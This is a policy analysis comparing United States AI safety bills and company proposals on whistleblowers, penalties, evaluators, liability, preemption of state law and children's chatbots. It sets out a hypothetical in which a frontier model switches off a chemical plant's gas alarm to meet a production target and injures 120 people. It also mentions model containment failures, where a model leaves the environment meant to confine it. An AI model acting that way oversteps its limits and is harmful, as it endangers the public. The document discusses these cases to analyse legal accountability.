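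The House discussion draft's whistleblower section protected only people who reported a violation of federal law. An engineer who warned officials that a legal training run was dangerous would have had no protection. Bullock called the lack of effective protection "a serious defect". He preferred a separate bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, which covers reports of substantial and specific dangers even if nobody has broken the law. He added that Trahan's office had signaled that it might fix the problem.

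The FRONTIER Act dropped the whistleblower section. It lets any member of the public, including employees, report an incident confidentially, but it doesn't stop a company from firing an employee it identifies as the source. On this point, a company's published proposal protects whistleblowers better than the bill legislators introduced about six weeks later. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino says the company's October bill would at least let states keep their own whistleblower laws.

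### Penalties

The FRONTIER Act sets a fine of up to $1 million per violation of its reporting or evaluation duties, and each day counts as a separate violation. The fine for operating without a current registration is $10,000 a day. The fine for defying an emergency order is up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

Anthropic's framework calls for fines that rise with repeated violations and "scale with global annual revenue", without giving a percentage.

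These systems would have quite different effects on the hypothetical large developer from the discussion of incentives. That developer has $20 billion in revenue, can earn $50 million by skipping its safety tests and releasing a model a month early, and faces a 25% chance that the government will find out.

| Penalty | Most it could pay for a 30-day violation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, one ordinary violation | $30 million | $7.5 million |
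| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $300 million | Close to $300 million, since the government would be watching |
| Revenue-linked fine, if set at 5% | $1 billion | $250 million |

A developer would still profit from a single ordinary violation, even if it was certain to be caught. It would take seven separate violations for the expected fine to exceed the gain, although the Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance. The fine for defying an emergency order is large enough to deter almost anyone. The FRONTIER Act would therefore deter a rich developer much more from defying an order than from neglecting the routine work that might make an order unnecessary.

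Daily fines fall hardest on small developers. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue could lose that much in 20 days over a single violation.

Incentive theory predicted that a large AI company would resist penalties that grow with its revenue. Anthropic publicly asked for them, while the legislators chose fixed amounts, which are easier for a company of Anthropic's size to absorb. This is real evidence against the simplest account of company drafting, but it is limited. A company that does not specify the percentage has not committed itself to a large fine, since even a fine of 0.01% of revenue grows with revenue.

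### Who can change the rule

A legislature can't foresee which tests will matter for future models, which makes an agency's power to update the requirements important. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and requires a review at least once a year. The Under Secretary also sets minimum standards for licensed evaluators' assessments and can revoke a license if new technology makes an evaluator's methods obsolete. For all of these rules, the Under Secretary must follow the usual federal procedure of publishing a proposal and considering public comments.

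The discussion draft would have let Commerce set the "minimum quality" of the documents that developers publish, so a company could not comply by posting a few vague pages. Bullock regards this kind of power as one of the main advantages of a federal law. State agencies have much less capacity to write and maintain such technical rules.

The FRONTIER Act requires a developer to respond in writing to its evaluator's recommendations within 14 days, and the evaluator must then say whether the response is adequate. But the Act doesn't expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. A developer could reply on time, change nothing and face no emergency order as long as the danger was not imminent. The Under Secretary could close this gap by regulation, because the Act calls for rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory.

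By Hashim's account, Anthropic's October bill would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The bill would also override state laws on several of the same subjects, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, argued that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can evolve. Hashim calls the rigidity "indefensible" for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that fully self-improving AI might arrive within a year.

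One argument for limiting the agency's power is that an administration that can tighten rules can also loosen them, or write them to hurt a company it dislikes. Anthropic's June framework addressed this risk by pairing rulemaking with "safeguards—procedural, judicial, and structural—against overbroad discretion". It would also have had an agency review the coverage criteria at least once a year. The October bill prevents bad rules about evaluators by barring Commerce from making any rules about them.

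### Where Anthropic's texts ask for more

Anthropic's proposals are stronger on security than the FRONTIER Act, which requires a developer's safety framework to cover how the developer protects unreleased model weights from tampering or theft. Anthropic's June framework would require a security program for the whole development environment, including training systems, internal processes and outside partners. Developers would have to test their defenses regularly against both hackers and disloyal employees and tell the government what kinds of weakness they found. Evaluators with access to unprotected versions of a model would also need strong security. Hashim calls the October bill's security provisions good.

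By Hashim's account, Anthropic's draft also covers containment failures, in which a model gets out of the environment its developer meant to confine it to. The FRONTIER Act requires a report after a developer loses control of a model, but has no separate section on containment. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add such language after the incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face. Anthropic's draft seems to have been ahead of the legislators' bill on this subject, perhaps because the company wrote it later and knew about the incident.

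Anthropic's texts also cover automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act doesn't tell evaluators to look for such research, though they might examine it if it made one of the Act's listed catastrophes more likely.

These provisions would cost Anthropic money and could expose embarrassing failures. But they would be relatively easy for Anthropic to accept if it already does most of the work they require, as the theory of raising rivals' costs would predict. They mostly add duties for developers, whereas the weaker parts of the October bill limit what officials can do to a developer.

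### From June to October

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that the company now wanted the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous releases, "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". He wrote that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had so far concentrated on policies that would keep options open or give the world better information. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) agreed that the new ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington, and predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance.

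The claim was reasonable at the time, since Bullock's list of the discussion draft's main safety provisions includes no power to suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act added that power in July. When Politico published Anthropic's bill in October, the company's proposal on suspension no longer went further than the legislators', as it had in June, but less far.

Part of this change is smaller than it looks, because the October bill's reliance on a court is consistent with Anthropic's framework. The framework listed several ways to block models without committing the company to any one of them. The bill uses one of those options, which requires the agency to sue for every remedy instead of acting alone. The framework also allowed for policymakers to begin with a lighter approach and strengthen it later.

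Other changes are harder to reconcile with the June text. The framework listed four violations that could justify a fine or a ban on releasing further models. One was a finding, by the evaluator or in the developer's own risk assessment, that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards. The other three were failing to publish the required reports, hiring an unqualified or biased evaluator, and giving an evaluator too little time or access. Under the October bill, the government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent catastrophe. A developer that obstructed its evaluator might face other consequences, but it could keep releasing models.

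The role of the evaluator's finding also changed. One of the June safeguards would have barred the agency from relying on its own opinion of the risk, so a case against a dangerous model would have rested on an assessment by the developer or its evaluator. The October text required Commerce to build a separate case, and the court did not have to defer to the evaluator. The June text also suggested provisional remedies for imminent risks. These would lapse unless a court upheld them within a set period, which is close to the system in the FRONTIER Act. The framework's list of safeguards included no requirement that a court weigh the developer's losses.

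### The October criticism and Anthropic's reply

Hashim concluded that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and "reads like Anthropic's business interests winning out". Calvin said it made him "viscerally angry". He thought it would probably make a court order against a frontier model harder to get than under existing law, partly because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

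Cimino replied in a public statement, which Mowshowitz reproduces and answers point by point. He said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that had asked what its framework might look like as a bill. He added that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He called the power to halt a model "substantial" and said it "should be guarded against abuse", so courts should apply a meaningful standard, but the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared the proposal to the way courts can act quickly on urgent workplace or chemical dangers.

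Mowshowitz rejected the comparison. Workplace accidents and chemical leaks are ordinary dangers, he wrote, while a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. Even for dangerous workplaces, the government can get a temporary restraining order from a court without first notifying the employer. He wanted officials to be able to take a model down and defend the decision afterwards, in a formal process that the company could quickly challenge. He added that the government may only be able to see inside a developer through an evaluator the developer chose. The weak rules on evaluators therefore make Commerce's heavy burden even harder to meet, because a lenient evaluator may never give it the evidence it needs to go to court.

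Cimino also said that the bill would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. This seems to conflict with Stanciuc's report that the bill bars any other agency or official from suspending a model. If Cimino is right, officials could still issue an order like the one in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and the bill would give the company little protection against the kind of action it had most reason to fear.

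That order is the best explanation for Anthropic's caution. It formally barred only foreign nationals from using the model. Bullock, who takes no position on whether the order was justified, describes a government that was apparently caught by surprise and relied on powers nobody had designed for AI systems. After that experience, a company could reasonably want a judge to approve the next such order. Even Hashim describes the bill as the work of a company targeted by a "capricious executive branch". Mowshowitz also takes the risk of abuse seriously, and adds that the order damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology.

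But Bullock concluded from the same episode that Congress should give the government clearer and somewhat stronger powers, with proper procedures. The FRONTIER Act shows what that might look like. Its emergency order would be the only federal route for addressing imminent catastrophic risks, so a developer could sue over any other action taken on that ground, even by the President. On paper, the Act would protect developers from improvised orders while letting the government act quickly, though an administration might evade the limit by giving a different reason for its action.

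Fear of abuse therefore explains some of the October bill's clauses better than others. It explains why the bill requires going to court first and denies deference to Commerce. It could also explain why the bill doesn't let Commerce license evaluators, since a hostile official might approve only those willing to fail a disfavored company. It does not explain well why the bill denies deference to evaluators, whom the developer hires, or why it counts the developer's losses as a reason not to block a model. A judge deciding the case independently can catch an abusive petition without either clause.

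Cimino offered another explanation, that some members of Congress are deeply reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't also limit regulation. A company hoping to win their votes might ask for less than it wants. This explanation is less convincing because some legislators were willing to support licensing and emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties when Anthropic was circulating its draft. Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's draft on the grounds that offering weak terms as a template as late as September could pull the negotiations towards them.

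Anthropic promised revisions within days, mostly to the clauses on state law. Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. If the company makes these changes, a state could supply some of the standards that the company's federal bill leaves out. He promised only to keep discussing the burden of proof for blocking a model.

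## Liability and the overriding of state law

Licensing, testing and blocking powers apply before an accident, while liability rules determine who pays after one. Preemption determines whether states may add their own rules. Both can reduce a developer's burdens instead of adding to them, so if the economic theories are right, companies' proposals here should clearly show self-interest. But OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for quite different things on both, and some of the terms most favorable to developers came from legislators.

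### One accident under each text

Under negligence, the usual rule in American law, an injured person must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the developer must pay for harm it causes even if it was careful. Courts apply strict liability to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and in a modified form to defective products. A safe harbor protects a developer from liability if it meets stated conditions, even if it was careless. Safe harbors often exclude recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a serious risk.

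Suppose a consulting engineer leaves a frontier model in charge of a chemical plant's controls overnight. The model switches off a gas alarm to meet a production target, and chlorine drifts into the nearest town, seriously injuring 120 people and causing them $200 million in losses. The developer had published a safety protocol and followed it. Its testers had seen the model switch off alarms several times, but they carelessly blamed the test software and told nobody outside the company.

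Under negligence law, the injured people would have a good case against the developer, because a reasonable company would have looked into the alarms. They could also sue the plant and the engineer.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would probably have ended the case against the developer. The bill covered "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by an unsupervised model that would be a crime if a person did it. Switching off a gas alarm could well be such a crime. The developer would then be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and its testers were only careless.

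If the gas had injured 90 people, the harm would not have counted as "critical" and all 90 could have sued. The bill therefore protected developers only from the largest claims.

The conditions for this protection were light. A developer had to publish a protocol and a report on each model, and follow the protocol until it released the model. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of its tests and safeguards. If the plant had reported a disabled alarm after the release and the developer had broken its promise to investigate, the developer would have kept its protection unless a court found the failure reckless. A developer could also qualify by writing a similar protocol and either accepting the European code's safety requirements or signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. This alternative did not expressly require the developer to follow its protocol.

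*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That overstates the bill's reach, since developers would still have faced smaller claims and claims of recklessness. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI". That would place the bill towards the company-drafted end of the scale.

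In May, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that the company did not support the safe harbor. She said OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help align state rules with emerging national standards, and had been "silent" on the liability provision. This explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 described publishing the protocol and the report only as conditions for avoiding liability. Without the safe harbor, the bill would have done almost nothing.

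The Illinois General Assembly's record of the bill, *SB3444* (2026), lists no vote. The last entry, from 22 May, shows that the Senate sent the bill back to the committee that assigns legislation. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, the stricter bill that became law in July. Legal Examiner points out that SB 315 gives people hurt by AI no right to sue under it, so the 120 people in the example would still depend on ordinary law.

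In its June blueprint, OpenAI wrote that liability rules should "preserve accountability for severe harms" and not provide "blanket safe harbors". The word "blanket" leaves room for a safe harbor with conditions, like the one in SB 3444. The Institute for Security and Technology calls liability the hardest part of the blueprint to pin down. Liability would give the other obligations consequences, but OpenAI states it as a single principle and doesn't say whether injured people would have to prove carelessness, recklessness or neither.

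Anthropic was more specific in its June framework, proposing that compliance with federal rules should not give a developer immunity, a safe harbor or even a presumption in its favor under state law. The 120 people could sue as before. The developer could still offer its compliance as evidence that it had taken care, but a court would not have to accept it as proof.

### Proposals from legislators and academics

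Legislators have proposed both weaker and stronger liability than this. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect a developer from lawsuits over errors its product makes when a professional, such as a doctor or engineer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish the model's specifications and document its known failures, and it loses the protection if it acts recklessly. In the chlorine example, the developer would probably lose its immunity because the testers kept quiet about the alarms. If it had disclosed the problem, the injured people would have to sue the engineer or the plant instead, and the engineer's insurance might not cover $200 million. The RISE Act gives developers a stronger reason to reveal faults than SB 3444 did, but it moves the cost to people with less money.

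The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Injured people could sue under federal law for a defective design or a failure to warn. For example, a developer would struggle to defend a design that let a model switch off alarms if a simple lock would have prevented it. The bill would also stop developers from using contract terms to avoid liability, and it would let states pass stricter laws.

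Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, would go further. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues for strict liability and for punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victims' losses. Ordinary liability can't deter the worst catastrophes, because the company would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, and there might be no court left to hear the case. Weil would charge the company for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it, while the company can still pay.

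In simplified form, the punitive damages for one such accident would be

D = p × H ÷ q

Here p is the chance that the model causes a catastrophe, H is the cost of that catastrophe, and q is the chance of a smaller accident with the same cause. Suppose the fault behind the disabled alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of causing an accident like the chlorine leak. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion, and dividing that by the 1 in 10 chance of the smaller accident gives punitive damages of $10 billion.

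If fixing the fault costs $500 million, a developer that would owe only compensation has no financial reason to fix it, because it expects to pay a tenth of $200 million, or $20 million. With punitive damages, it expects to pay $1.02 billion, so fixing the fault is cheaper.

The main difficulty is that nobody knows p. If a court's estimate is ten times too high, the damages will be too. The Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, and in this example they are 50 times the compensation. Few companies could pay $10 billion, which is why Weil would also require developers to carry insurance. The Center for AI Policy's model bill included criminal liability, which can deter executives even if their company has no money left.

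### The case for a safe harbor

A company worth $2 billion can't lose more than that, whether the claim is for $3 billion or $50 billion, so a larger potential claim gives it little extra reason to be careful but may make insurance impossible to buy. Juries also judge a company's testing after they know how the accident happened, so precautions that were reasonable at the time can look careless. Under a safe harbor, a developer knows in advance which precautions are enough to protect it from liability. Companies also have a reason to accept outside testing before a legislature can pass a law requiring it.

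Quartz (2026) quotes OpenAI as supporting "approaches like this" because they focus on reducing the risk of serious harm from the most advanced systems. The company added that these approaches still let people and businesses use the technology.

Congress has accepted such arguments before. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the nuclear industry's liability for an accident, and a 1986 law restricts lawsuits against vaccine makers. But in both cases, injured people get another source of money in return for losing part of their right to sue. Nuclear operators must buy insurance and contribute to a common pool, and a tax on vaccines pays for a compensation program. SB 3444 did not offer injured people a fund of this kind.

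The bill also set an unusually low standard of fault. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when an activity is highly dangerous, liability typically doesn't depend on the company's state of mind. Weil told her that the bill gave "near total protection" from liability for extreme events in exchange for a very weak requirement. He is not neutral, since he has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability, but the bill's text supports his description.

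Safe harbors can also weaken other parts of a law. Bullock considers the threat of lawsuits the only restraint on hiring lenient auditors under a law like Illinois's, and safe harbors would remove that threat for the worst accidents. The case for a safe harbor is therefore strongest when an independent body sets the standard and checks that developers meet it, and a fund pays the victims. Dean Ball's proposal for private certification includes an outside check on the developer, but SB 3444 did not require one.

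The year before, OpenAI had asked for a related arrangement in a letter about California's SB 53. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, an essay critical of the letter, objects to letting voluntary commitments, such as agreements with federal agencies, replace enforceable state law. OpenAI's request concerned a developer's duties under the statute, not its liability to victims. But SB 3444 also lets a developer qualify for protection through a federal agreement, so that clause is unlikely to have been a drafting accident.

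### What each text would override

In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for protection from both state rules and liability. The submission, signed by the company's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed that companies work with a federal agency on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". In return, they would get "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on frontier model security. Lehane cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had already proposed that year and argued that such a patchwork threatened America's lead over China. In an interview quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), he said that part of the incentive for companies to take part ought to be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

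Preemption then became the administration's policy. President Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in November 2025 and issued an executive order on preemption a month later (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center*, 2026). In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year override of state laws in their discussion draft (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

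| Text | State laws that would fall | Limits and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's submission, March 2025 | Rules that "focus on frontier model security", such as SB 1047 | Only for companies that join the federal partnership |
| White House framework, March 2026, as Morgan Lewis describes it | Laws that are unduly burdensome or inconsistent with federal policy | Certain general laws survive, as does state control over the state's own use of AI |
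| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks" | A federal framework must be "in place" |
| Discussion draft, June 2026, as Bullock quotes it | Laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" | Lasts three years; general laws and "post-deployment activities" are exempt |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Laws on the specific functions Congress has "expressly chosen to occupy" | Federal law must match the framework's strongest measures; state lawsuits survive |
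| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some state AI laws, including powers to suspend a model | State whistleblower laws survive, according to Anthropic |

Small differences in these phrases can decide whether a state law stays in force. Suppose a state bans the sale of chatbots trained on children's medical records. The ban regulates sales, but a company can obey it only by changing how it trains its models. A federal law that overrode any state law "relating to" AI development would override the ban. One that overrode only laws that "expressly" regulate development probably would not, because the ban is written as a rule about sales.

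The discussion draft's phrase "specifically regulating" falls between the two. Bullock expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as what it names. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law stopped states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Court reasoned that the sales ban in effect regulated them. The hypothetical chatbot law would probably fail for the same reason.

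On this reading, the draft would override much more than the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock thinks it would almost certainly invalidate Colorado's law on automated decisions and Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. The draft might also override state laws on children's chatbots if developers could realistically comply only by changing how they train their models.

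On this provision, the legislators' draft takes more power from the states than either OpenAI or Anthropic publicly asked for. In their June proposals, OpenAI lists youth protection among the areas in which states should keep experimenting, while Anthropic would confine preemption to functions such as catastrophic-risk testing and asks courts to resolve any ambiguity in the states' favor. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes Anthropic's position as a direct shot at the White House's attempt to block state AI laws.

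The comparison somewhat favors the companies, because a set of principles doesn't have to hold up in court. Obernolte and Trahan had to choose words that courts would apply to hundreds of existing and future laws. Anthropic struggled with the same task in its October bill and soon promised to reword it. The three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's draft also protects the states, while neither company's June text includes an end date.

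### Reverse federalism and the price of a deal

OpenAI calls its 2026 approach "reverse federalism", in which states first work out common rules, then Congress adopts them for the whole country and bars states from regulating the subject themselves. The blueprint treats SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation for the federal law, "not its endpoint".

In March 2025, OpenAI wanted companies to be free to refuse federal testing, and it wanted liability protection for those that agreed. By June 2026, it accepted mandatory evaluations and audits and rejected blanket safe harbors. The main element common to both texts is the request for preemption of state law. OpenAI probably cares about preemption, since it kept that request while changing the terms around it, although the White House and several legislators wanted the same thing.

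When states pass stronger AI laws, Congress may have to offer stricter federal rules in exchange for overriding them. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May that Obernolte's offer of transparency rules in exchange for a freeze on state laws had become untenable once Illinois required third-party audits. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported the Illinois bill, said safety advocates "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". The discussion draft, published about a week later, contained an audit system stricter than Illinois's. But Obernolte and Trahan had been negotiating for months, so the Illinois vote may not have caused the draft's stricter audit rules.

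The same argument exposes a weakness in reverse federalism. If state experiments produced the consensus and pushed Congress to match it, a permanent override ends the process that OpenAI praises. Bullock considers this a greater loss than losing the state laws already in force. He writes that the first state laws were a starting point, and that as AI becomes more capable, states will probably pass measures in 2027, 2028 and 2029 that were politically unrealistic in 2026.

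Critics of the discussion draft disagreed about whether any trade was acceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation, according to ArcaMax. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk, but said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". He pointed out that states had already done far more than the draft would on child safety and consumer protection.

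Bullock would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which federal rules on audits, transparency and incident reports replace only the state rules on those subjects. He thinks most of the AI safety community would drop its opposition to such a bill. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called OpenAI's version of the trade a possible "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good.

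For a developer that already follows SB 53, one-to-one preemption would change little at first. The Future of Privacy Forum found that the discussion draft's safety framework requirements closely resemble those in the state laws they would replace. The gain would come from a federal agency with the staff and legal power to raise the standard later, so it matters when that agency starts work.

### The gap between override and replacement

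A statute can cancel state laws on the day it takes effect, but an agency needs time to hire staff, write rules and learn to test models. As a result, the old duties can end well before the new ones begin.

OpenAI's blueprint gives the testing of new models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the Commerce Department. It would make those tests compulsory only once CAISI has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". If Congress enacted the blueprint with immediate preemption of state law, and CAISI took two years to meet that condition, no state could require a frontier model to pass a safety test during those two years, and no federal agency would require one either. Even after that, a developer could release its model without penalty whenever CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or equipment.

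Some of the blueprint's duties could take effect immediately, because companies already publish safety frameworks under state law and a federal statute could require the same documents. Existing state laws don't require government testing before release, so the public's loss during those two years would be the states' power to respond if a new danger appeared.

OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define when a framework is "in place." If that means only once CAISI is testing models, state laws would survive until then. If it means as soon as the president signs the bill, state laws could be overridden before testing begins. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund CAISI and give it permanent legal authority, which would shorten any gap between the end of state laws and the start of testing.

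Anthropic's June condition concerns the strength of the federal law, and it also takes effect when Congress "enacts" the law. The potential gap is smaller, because developers would have to engage an independent evaluator within six months. In the discussion draft, the delay would use up part of the preemption period. If the three years began at enactment and the government took 18 months to license the first auditors, the states would give up three years of lawmaking for 18 months of licensed audits.

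Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement is operating. Illinois's audit requirement, for example, could end for each developer on the day a federally licensed auditor starts work at that developer. Neither company's June text contains such a clause.

### Are the overrides more precise than the duties?

The Institute for Security and Technology finds that OpenAI's blueprint specifies the faster structural elements, "preemption above all", much more fully than the methods for measuring risk. We might expect this difference if companies care more about escaping state law than about accepting federal duties.

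The criticism is fair, but it applies to only part of the document. OpenAI's blueprint has about two sentences on preemption and far more on duties and institutions. Those two sentences identify a subject on which state law would end and several on which it would continue. The testing provisions give no computing threshold, no number of days for an evaluation and no level of risk that counts as too high. A legislature could therefore turn the preemption passage into law with fewer additional decisions than the testing provisions would require, though it would still have to decide when the override begins and whether it applies to lawsuits.

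The pattern is clearer in OpenAI's earlier positions. The March 2025 submission put preemption in the heading of its first section and named a California bill as an example of what should be preempted. Under its proposal, companies could decline every duty. SB 3444 used exact numbers to define the harms for which a developer would not have to pay, but it defined the developer's duties much more loosely. For example, the protocol had to include an "illustrative summary" of actions the developer "may take" if a model proved dangerous.

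Anthropic's framework sets out duties over several pages, with deadlines for reports and lists of what evaluators may see. Its paragraph on preemption is also detailed, but almost all of that detail is about protecting state law.

Under Anthropic's June framework, Congress should not override state law unless the federal system meets or exceeds the framework's strongest measures. The October bill fell short of those measures on both evaluators and the power to block a model, so by Anthropic's own condition it did not justify overriding any state law. Yet an Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

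## Rival texts on children's chatbots and automated decisions

OpenAI's federal blueprint leaves out the everyday harms of AI products, but in California the company put forward a text on one of them, the harm that chatbots can do to children. A children's advocacy group had already filed a rival text for the same ballot, so the two can be compared clause by clause. Workday's model bill can be compared in a similar way with rival texts on software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home.

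### A law, a veto and two ballot measures

A companion chatbot is, roughly, a chatbot that can keep up a relationship with its user. In October 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have stopped companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, among other things. Newsom objected that the bill could lead to a total ban on minors' use, according to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's lobbyists had also opposed AB 1064.

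The bill's sponsor, the advocacy group Common Sense Media, then turned to a ballot initiative, which lets Californians pass a law by popular vote if enough of them sign a petition. The group's initiative, the California Kids AI Safety Act, reused much of the vetoed bill's language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*.

On 5 December 2025, the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a competing measure on OpenAI's behalf (Ballotpedia, *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*). *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk, 2025) took nearly all of its duties from SB 243, which Newsom had already signed. Like that law, it would require companies to have a protocol for conversations about suicide, to remind users known to be minors every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break, and to take reasonable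 measures against sexual images.

The new material in OpenAI's measure was in its general provisions. The legislature could amend the measure only by a two-thirds vote of each house, and only in ways that furthered its purposes. Another clause named Common Sense Media's California Kids AI Safety Act, which would be "null and void" if voters approved both measures and OpenAI's got more votes. A parent who voted for both could therefore have ended up with little more than the rules California already had. The measure's stated aim was to protect the 2025 law from "opponents of AI" who wanted to block it. CalMatters (2026) reported that critics called the filing manipulative.

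### What each measure would have required

The two sides merged their measures within five weeks. On 8 January 2026, Hiltachk's law firm, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, replaced OpenAI's text with a joint one, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The table compares the joint text with the two original measures. The column on Common Sense Media's measure is based on the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), an official analysis for voters and legislators.

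| Provision | OpenAI, December | Common Sense Media | Joint measure, January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Companion chatbots, with exclusions for some games and voice assistants | Companion chatbots without those exclusions, and other AI products used by or on children | Public chatbots that mainly simulate conversation, except voice assistants and single-topic tools |
| Harmful features | Reasonable measures against sexual content; a suicide protocol | Ban on offering minors a chatbot capable of listed harmful behavior | Reasonable measures against a longer list of content |
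| Outside audits | None | By auditors the state certifies | Yearly, by auditors who need no certificate |
| State penalty per violation | None | $25,000 | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 if willful or for false information |
| Lawsuits by families | Yes, for any violation | Yes, with triple damages | Only for breaches of the SB 243 duties |

The three texts define a covered product differently. Suppose a ten-year-old talks every night to a smart speaker that remembers what she told it the day before. Common Sense Media's measure would have covered the speaker. OpenAI's December text probably would have too, because it excluded speakers only if they did not sustain a relationship. The joint measure's new duties would not have applied, because they exempted voice assistants on consumer devices even if they sustained a relationship. In another respect, the joint measure was broader than OpenAI's December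 text. It covered general chatbots whether or not they could meet a user's "social needs", so a company could not avoid the new duties by arguing that its chatbot was only a study aid.

The main dispute over harmful features was about the word "capable". A chatbot built on a language model can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough. If testers got a chatbot to encourage a crash diet once in 10,000 attempts, it would arguably be capable of doing so, and Common Sense Media's measure might have required the company to withdraw it from everyone under 18. The joint measure would only have required the company to show that it had taken reasonable steps. Newsom raised the same difficulty when he vetoed AB 1064, so a company's preference for "reasonable measures" is weak evidence of self-interest.

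Other clauses in the joint measure are harder to defend. According to its opening section, the measure would prohibit designs that "simulate romantic relationships" with minors, but the operative clause covers romantic role-play only if it involves explicit sexual content, tells the child to engage in sexual conduct, or "materially interfere[s]" with real relationships. A chatbot could therefore have played a 13-year-old's boyfriend for months if it did none of these things. OpenAI's own rules for ChatGPT are stricter and prohibit romantic engagement with teenagers, according to *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* (O'Leary, 2026).

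The joint measure also defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. Companies had to assess and reduce only foreseeable risks of severe harm. A company that found its chatbot was making teenagers withdraw from their friends could have left this out of its risk assessment unless it foresaw physical injury. However, a separate clause required reasonable measures against outputs designed to isolate children.

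OpenAI's December text protected only users whom a company "knows" to be minors and did not require the company to find out, so a company that never asked would have had few duties. Common Sense Media's bans on offering products to minors would have been hard to obey without a way to tell who was a minor. The joint measure required companies to estimate each user's age range and apply protective defaults if they could not. But it also required them to treat the estimate as the user's real age unless they had "actual knowledge" to the contrary. If the software classified a 15-year-old as an adult and she then mentioned her tenth-grade homework, the company could argue that it suspected her age but did not know it.

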